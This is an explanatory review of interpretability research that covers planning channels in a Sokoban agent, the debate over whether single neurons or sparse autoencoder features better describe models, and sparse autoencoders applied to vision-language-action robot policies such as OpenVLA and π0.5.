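The researchers describe the 21 unlabelled channels, which are among the 37, as not very useful. The small drop supports this, but the test erased only stored values, so these channels may still matter for calculations within a step. They may also contain part of the plan. A linear fit based on the board and future moves had an average correlation of 0.40 with the unlabelled channels, not far below the 0.48 for combined path channels. The researchers also wrote "some box-left-moves?" in their notes on one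 unlabelled channel.

### Changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues next set the path channels to values that should produce a different move. They appear to have scored this as generously as the probes, counting a case as a success if any alternative move worked.

| What they edited | Single channels | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The advantage for boxes is small and could be due to the probe study using harder test levels. The advantage for the player is probably too large to explain this way. The 53.2% score is still modest, partly because the agent channels affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude moves that push a box.

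They think the probes did worse because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Suppose the network uses only the first of two correlated channels, and a probe gives both a weight of 1. To raise the probe's output by 10, the edit adds 5 to each channel, so half of the change goes to a channel the network doesn't use.

Editing the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but that rate is less impressive because those channels lie just before the output.

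### Evidence from the weights

The labels came from activations, so the weights between channels provide a further check on them. A kernel in this network is a 3 × 3 grid of weights that determines how much a square and its eight neighbours in one channel add to that square in another. If a "box right" channel really holds a path, extending the path to the right requires a large weight on the left-hand neighbour, and building it backwards from a target requires a large weight on the right-hand neighbour.

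Taufeeque and colleagues found both patterns, as well as kernels that extend paths around corners. Other weights start paths at boxes and targets, and add negative values at walls. The same kernels carry those negative values back along a path, erasing the path so another can replace it. When two directions compete on one square, negative weights between their channels suppress the weaker one.

The clearest pictures of these kernels are averages, and many individual kernels are shifted or spread out by a square or two. The weights also aren't fully independent of the labels, since the weights produce the activations. But nobody used the weights to choose the labels, and if the labels were wrong, there would be little reason to expect the weights to point in the right directions.

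Neuroscientists who demix recordings rarely have direct evidence of how strongly cells are connected, because electrodes and microscopes record the cells' activity but not the strength of their connections. Researchers often have to infer connections from timing, which can mislead them because slow signals can correlate by chance. In an artificial network, the weights specify exactly how channels interact on any input, including levels on which the agent has never been run.

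Researchers can use weights with demixed features too. If v is the direction of one feature and u is the direction that reads out another, the connection between them through a weight matrix W is:

uᵀWv

For single channels, this is one entry of W. If the demixing gets u or v wrong, the result blends several connections, so an error in the features also causes an error in the wiring.

A picture of the weights can still suggest a mechanism that matters little in practice, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of its predictions:

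- **Competing paths:** on a level with two equally good paths, they deleted the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels. Both paths then stayed active instead of one suppressing the other.
- **Backtracking:** they made negative values positive in cases from 512 levels where a path was about to fade. This kept the neighbouring part of the path active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.
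- **Path length:** they started the network with two partial paths, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer path, 13 squares instead of 7. When they left the longer path three squares short, it chose the shorter one.

The path-length test is persuasive because the mechanism predicts a mistake that a sensible planner wouldn't make. The network favours a path that connects early, which is usually also the shortest. But this test and the one on competing paths each used only one constructed level.

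The mechanism also suggested a way to solve larger boards. Suppose each extension passes on 90% of a path's strength. After ten squares, 35% is left. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises 0.9 to 1.08, so the path no longer fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the network's recurrent weights by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, up from 15 × 15. It also solved a 40 × 40 level. (The factor for that level is 1.4 in the main text, but according to the appendix, 1.2 worked and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.) Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so this success is weaker evidence for the path channels in particular.

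### Four more networks

The researchers then examined four networks trained from other random seeds, so the network itself changed, unlike when an SAE is retrained on one model. They labelled channels automatically by how well each predicted future moves, and found 28 to 36 box and agent channels per network. All four networks had the extension kernels, and most also had the pattern of competing directions. The automatic labels are rough, with an F1 score of 0.74 against the manual labels for box and agent channels in the first network.

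Saved copies of the first network from early in training provide a comparison similar to an untrained network. Taufeeque and colleagues scored the competition between directions as:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

Here "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself, and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. The score rose from about −1 to +1 within the first 1% of training. The structure is clearly a product of training, but it may have developed more gradually than the score rose, because the score reaches +1 as soon as "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are. For example, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same score as 0.5 and −0.2.

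Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. They studied only one network design and one game.

### The debate on single neurons

Researchers have debated for years whether single neurons in larger networks are meaningful, and Cammarata's essay drew wide attention to the question in October 2026. The debate is mostly about neurons in the feed-forward blocks of transformers. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, a view that helped make SAEs popular. It cited a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

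Cammarata now blames InceptionV1's architecture for much of the mixing of unrelated things in its neurons. After ordinary improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, instead of mixtures of unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mixtures in that model, although the judgments of interpretability come from an informal essay.

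Cammarata finds one main job for most neuron poles in the language model. About another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These counts are hard to pin down partly because many neurons seem to acquire meanings in steps. One responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron train might count this as one job, even if it looked like two in the finished neuron.

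*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, because labeling each neuron does not explain how thousands of them work together.

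Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is about neurons' outputs, so it does not contradict the older finding that neurons often respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after researchers change many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. Their paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

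Tigges and colleagues tested whether a language model could use written descriptions of neurons to tell text that activates a neuron from random text. It did so with 95% accuracy. This is weak evidence, since features of randomised networks can also be easy to describe. A stronger result is that activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

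### Neurons compared with SAEs

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with SAE features on standard benchmarks and included neurons from untrained models. The table shows results for middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Higher probing scores and lower absorption scores are better.

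| Features | Probing, Gemma | Absorption, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Absorption, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.879 | 0.097 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Neurons, untrained model | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.837 | 0.002 |

Neurons score nearly as well as SAEs on probing and better on absorption. But untrained neurons score only somewhat lower on probing and also show almost no absorption, so these scores give little evidence about which features are real. The comparison does show that the SAE's extra training helped very little on these tests.

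Ye and colleagues also studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to imitate a whole feed-forward block. Most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the original block, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may be producing features that the block doesn't have. But a good transcoder should also find features that match no single neuron if the block represents features in superposition.

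However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did in AlexNet, an older image model.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear function, superposition could still occur in the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer block adds its output. Ye and colleagues note that a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A model with 30 such blocks has 120 neurons for each dimension, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be perpendicular.

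Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, SAEs on the residual stream would still be needed even with clean neurons.

The Sokoban network has a similar contrast on a small scale. Two layers process the image before it reaches the memory, with no nonlinearity between them. For any invertible matrix M, their weights satisfy:

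W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

The channels between these layers could therefore be mixed in any way without changing what the network does, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights together instead of interpreting those channels. In the memory layers, each channel passes through its own nonlinearity, so mixing the channels would change the result. This can push training to align the plan with single channels, although AlexNet also has such nonlinearities and its neurons were still a poor basis. In a policy network, single units are worth trying first where each has its own nonlinearity, but there is much less reason to expect them to be meaningful in a running total like the residual stream.

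## Robot policies: good reconstruction, failed behaviour

Engineers often build robot policies on top of language models. Researchers mostly decompose the residual streams of these policies, where single units are least likely to be meaningful. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the white mug on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, encodes each movement as seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 bins. In π0.5, the vision-language model PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and then a smaller network, the action expert, produces a short sequence of continuous movements by gradually refining random noise. Researchers often test these policies in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each.

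Features in a VLA policy are hard to name because the policy outputs movements rather than words. In a language model, researchers can look up which words a feature promotes. A feature in a robot policy might move the gripper two centimetres to the left, which could be part of reaching for a mug, avoiding a bottle or repeating a memorised path. To find out which, researchers have to let the robot carry on with the task, which is slow. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) also argues that insights from language models are hard to transfer because VLA models mix input types and have hybrid architectures.

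### Running a robot on reconstructed activations

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on both policies. To test the SAEs, they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction throughout each rollout and counted how often the robot still completed its task.

| Part of the policy | Layer | Explained variance | Success, original | Success, reconstructed |
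|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never completed a task. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested. Even the π0.5 layers with the lowest explained variance, shown in the table, did better than any layer of OpenVLA.

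Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failure to its action tokens. A small error in the activations can change which bin a token selects, and the wrong movement changes the next camera image, so errors compound. Failed rollouts typically ended with the robot almost motionless. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy kept producing the same tiny movement. π0.5 outputs continuous values, which small errors disturb less.

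They did not test this explanation by changing OpenVLA's output format, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides a partial comparison. OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous values, succeeded 80% of the time with reconstructed activations. This supports the explanation, although OpenVLA-OFT is also more accurate to begin with.

A few very long activation vectors can also make explained variance misleading. If 2 of 1,000 vectors are 100 times as long as the rest, an SAE that rebuilds those two perfectly and outputs zero for the other 998 still accounts for 20,000 / 20,998, or about 95%, of the total squared length. OpenVLA has such vectors. For this reason, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) left two tokens per image out of their SAE's training data in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, and their SAE explained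 only about 80% of the variance at layer 20. If Jin and colleagues' data included such vectors, their 99.9% may be weak evidence that ordinary tokens were reconstructed well.

### Averaging over tokens

At each step, a VLA policy has separate activations for each image patch, each piece of the instruction and each part of the coming action. Some researchers average these activations before training an SAE, which can hide a serious error. Suppose two action tokens have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4). An SAE can reconstruct their average, (2, 2), perfectly, but writing that average back into both positions erases the difference between them.

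Grant and colleagues compared the two approaches on five policies:

| Policy | Success, SAE on each token | Success, SAE on averages |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

Averaging severely hurt two policies but helped X-VLA. The result also depends on how researchers write the reconstruction back into the policy. On OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA, the collapse disappeared when Grant and colleagues kept the part of the activations that the SAE did not capture. But that makes the test much easier, because the policy can still use what the SAE missed.

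They found a similar problem with a training term that encourages an SAE to give neighbouring time steps similar codes. Neighbouring steps are already alike in smooth recordings, and the term made their codes almost identical, raising the average similarity from 0.86 to 0.997. On three policies the SAE still explained at least 97% of the variance, but success fell on every policy tested. The codes apparently no longer distinguished phases such as approaching and grasping.

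### Ranking features by events

Testing thousands of features in full rollouts would take too long, so Jin and colleagues used the robot's own movements to choose candidates:

1. They reduced each path of the gripper to a few keyframes, the smallest set of points for which straight lines between them stay close to the path. Rollouts had about four to seven.
2. Within each task, they grouped keyframes with similar camera images, robot positions and progress through the task. They kept groups that appeared in at least half of the task's rollouts, such as a grasp or a release.
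3. They scored each feature by how much its activity changed around these events.

For a keyframe at time t, the score is:

score = max(0, Σ q(δ) z(t + δ))

Here z is the feature's activity and δ runs from −5 to 5 steps. The template q has the shape of a pulse, a step up or a step down, shifted so that its values sum to zero. With a window of three steps, the pulse template would be (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41). A feature with activities of 0, 1 and 0 would score 0.82, while one that stayed at 5 would score zero.

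The event definitions don't depend on the SAE, which avoids one kind of double dipping. But the method misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

Jin and colleagues compared this ranking with two simpler ones, average activity near events and average activity over whole rollouts, and with a random choice of features that were active at least once. They then removed one feature at a time with an edit that preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

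h′ = h + (α − 1) zd

Here h is the original activation, z the feature's strength, d its direction and α the new scale. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 1 leaves the activation unchanged. If the edit were applied to the reconstruction instead of h, an edit at layer 31 of OpenVLA would also include the reconstruction error, which on its own halves the success rate.

| Where | No edit | Event ranking | Active near events | Active overall | Random |
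|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The event ranking found clearly more important features than the simpler rankings did only in OpenVLA. In the π0.5 backbone, no single feature mattered much, but removing 16 random features together at layer 0 cut success on one suite from 98% to 8%. In the action expert, nearly any highly ranked feature was essential.

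Grant and colleagues also found the π0.5 action expert fragile. In most of its layers, removing a feature lowered the success rate on a task by 50 percentage points or more for at least 40% of feature-task pairs. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and the action expert of SmolVLA, the share of such pairs was below 10% at almost every layer.

One weakness of the random control is that all three rankings favour strongly active features, and removing a strong feature changes the activations more than removing a weak one. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared edits of equal size. In the action expert, weakening the top event-ranked feature by 40% lowered success from 99% to 77%. Equally large edits lowered it to 79.5% along PCA directions, 84% along ICA directions and 89% along random directions. The SAE feature's advantage over PCA is within the margin of error. In OpenVLA, no edit of this size had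 a clear effect, so the comparison cannot show whether the event ranking's success there was due to the size of the edits.

The features were not specific to one task either. When Jin and colleagues removed OpenVLA features chosen for one task, success fell by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 on another. They suggest that the features support movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

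The top features were not very repeatable either. When the SAEs were retrained from other seeds, at most two of the top five features matched between any two SAEs. Yet in the action expert, removing each SAE's own top three features one at a time still cut success by an average of 67 to 89 points. So different features can probably cover the same important part of the activations.

The way a robot moves can also change without affecting its success rate. Strengthening one top-ranked feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and it still succeeded in all 20 trials. But on another task, changing a randomly chosen feature raised a bowl by 6.1 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. A precise effect on behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the top-ranked features are special.

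### Memorised or general features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, asked whether such features represent general skills or memorised demonstrations. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes. They call it memorised if it is active in only a few episodes or scenes, often for most of the episode.

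They labelled 30 features by hand, 15 of each kind, for each of two training datasets: LIBERO and DROID, a larger and more varied collection of robot recordings. They then fitted a classifier to each set of labels. For LIBERO, the log-odds that a feature is general are:

−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ

Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active, o is the average number of times it switches on in such an episode, a is its average peak strength, and ℓ is the typical length of an active period as a share of the episode.

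| Policy and training data | Features classified | General |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 10.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite | 9,389 | 0.45% |

The classifier may undercount general features. Suppose a feature switches on once per episode in 90% of episodes, stays on for a tenth of the episode and peaks at a strength of 1. Its probability of being general is 45% (log-odds of −0.21), so the classifier labels it memorised. If it switched on twice per episode, the probability would be 84%. The classifier therefore scores a feature lower if it responds to an event that happens only once per task. One actual feature, for completing the task, was active in over 99% of episodes but got a probability of only 58%.

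The DROID classifier has different weights and would give the same once-per-episode feature a 79% chance of being general. Some difference is reasonable, because activity in 90% of episodes is stronger evidence of generality when the data are more varied. But part of the rise from 2.6% to 10.8% could come from the change of classifier. The OpenVLA figure is even less reliable, because it comes from a classifier fitted to π0.5 features.

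The LIBERO classifier correctly predicted each of its 30 labels from the other 29. This result is less impressive because the people who assigned the labels considered some of the same statistics and left out ambiguous features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds three statistics to these four, but it also relies on a classifier trained on human-labelled features.

Swann and colleagues recommend reading the percentages as comparisons between models. They found that some general features have the effects expected from their labels. In each of three tasks, strengthening a feature for the moment before a grasp made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. But they report that many features with clear patterns had limited or unpredictable effects.

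### Names that have to hold in new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues reject the conclusion that most features are memorised. They attribute it to Swann and colleagues training the SAE on the average of all tokens and having people name the features without testing the names on other episodes. The second criticism is slightly too strong, because Swann and colleagues did check by eye that a general feature's pattern reappeared in held-out episodes, although they set no numerical threshold.

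Ahmed and colleagues trained their SAEs on separate tokens and fixed a list of possible names before looking at any feature. Some names describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others the policy's next decision, such as "close the gripper". The simulator records when each is true. A feature can take a name if it meets three conditions:

- **Precision:** the name is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active.
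- **Recall:** the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the name is true.
- **Number of cases:** the feature is active at least 50 times.

They tried four thresholds for "active", from any activity up to 30% of the feature's maximum. If several names qualified, they chose the one with the highest recall. The name then had to meet the same conditions in episodes not used to choose it. The feature also had to be active in at least five of those episodes, with no more than half of its activity in any one.

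Suppose a feature is active at 200 moments, and the gripper is about to close at 186 of them, so the feature's precision is 0.93. If the gripper is about to close at a total of 2,000 moments, the feature's recall is only 0.093. The name still passes, even though the feature misses 91% of the cases. The rule therefore allows few false alarms but very large gaps, such as those that feature absorption causes.

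For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues trained on nine tasks from twelve starting positions each, then tested the names on eight new starting positions and on a tenth task. Some names for states and some for decisions held in both tests. No names held when they applied the same rule to single units of the layer, neurons, random directions or an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA. This is much better evidence than an automated interpretability score, which features of randomised networks can match. SAEs also clearly outperformed single units here, unlike in the Sokoban agent.

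The SAE's advantage was smaller on the action expert of a third policy, LingBot-VLA. For a pot-lifting task, the SAE had names that held for 28 decisions and 9 states, compared with up to 25 and 4 for single units. Many directions in an action expert track the upcoming movement, so it is easier to find movement names that hold there.

Even on OpenVLA, at most 31 decision features and 28 state features out of 16,384 kept their names at new starting positions in any suite. Together these make up at most 0.36% of the features, which is no higher than the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a general feature cannot get the right name if that name is missing from the list. Still, Ahmed and colleagues have shown only that some OpenVLA features have reliable names, which does not establish that most of its features are general.

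The named features can also help detect failures. On π0.5, a monitor using them ranked a failed episode above a successful one 99.1% of the time, about the same as one using the full activations (98.8%). Explaining failures was harder. A language model given the monitor's record named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

### Clamping a feature

To test whether a named feature affects movement, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value during rollouts of the unseen OpenVLA task. They measured the share of steps on which the robot moved in the named direction. These are four of the 14 cases:

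| Suite and movement | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, move along +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Object, move up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Object, move down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

In 12 of the 14 cases, the share rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00, and neither control raised it by more than 0.08. The random direction had the same size as the clamp, so the size of the edit can't explain the effect. This is strong evidence that these directions can control the arm, but weaker evidence about what the policy normally does, because the clamp pushes a feature beyond its usual range at every step. Removing the feature and checking whether the movement becomes rarer would test normal use more directly.

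π0.5 gave a surprising result. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x reduced such movement from 0.36 of steps to 0.06, while clamping random features gave 0.48. A feature associated with the opposite direction, −x, raised it to 1.00, but the robot then failed every task. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct, because classifiers trained with labels also pointed the wrong way. They conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 represents its decisions.

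That supports the name as a prediction but not as a description of what the feature does, because a feature can predict a movement almost perfectly and still push against it. This may happen because the action expert refines its movements over several steps and receives its own partly finished output as input. If the feature tracks how far that output already points along +x, raising the feature could make the network correct in the other direction.

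### What would settle the dispute

Ahmed and colleagues did not test their claim that averaging over tokens hides general features. Their SAEs also had four features for each dimension of the layer, while those of Swann and colleagues had one. A fair test would train two SAEs with the same number of features on the same layer of the same policy, one on averages and one on separate tokens, and then apply both the classifier and the naming rule to each. If the SAE trained on separate tokens had many more general features by both standards, Ahmed and colleagues would be right about averaging. If the result depended mainly on which standard was used, the two groups would be disagreeing about what "general" means.

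The second outcome is quite possible. A feature that is active in only one task could keep its name when that task starts from five new positions, but Swann and colleagues' classifier would probably classify it as memorised. Researchers should therefore also count how many tasks and scenes each named feature is active in.

Researchers should also move the objects, because a feature that seems to represent a bowl may represent only the place where the bowl usually stands. Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's activations on a real robot arm running π0.5 during one task and replayed them during another. The robot performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the robot went to the old location in all 50 trials.

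Ahmed and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulation with objects moved and rotated. The names given to SAE features still held in the new layouts for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single units. This is their best evidence against pure memorisation, though each SAE feature still needs to be tested separately to see whether it follows the object or the object's usual position. Even if a policy contains features that follow objects, it could still replay memorised movements.
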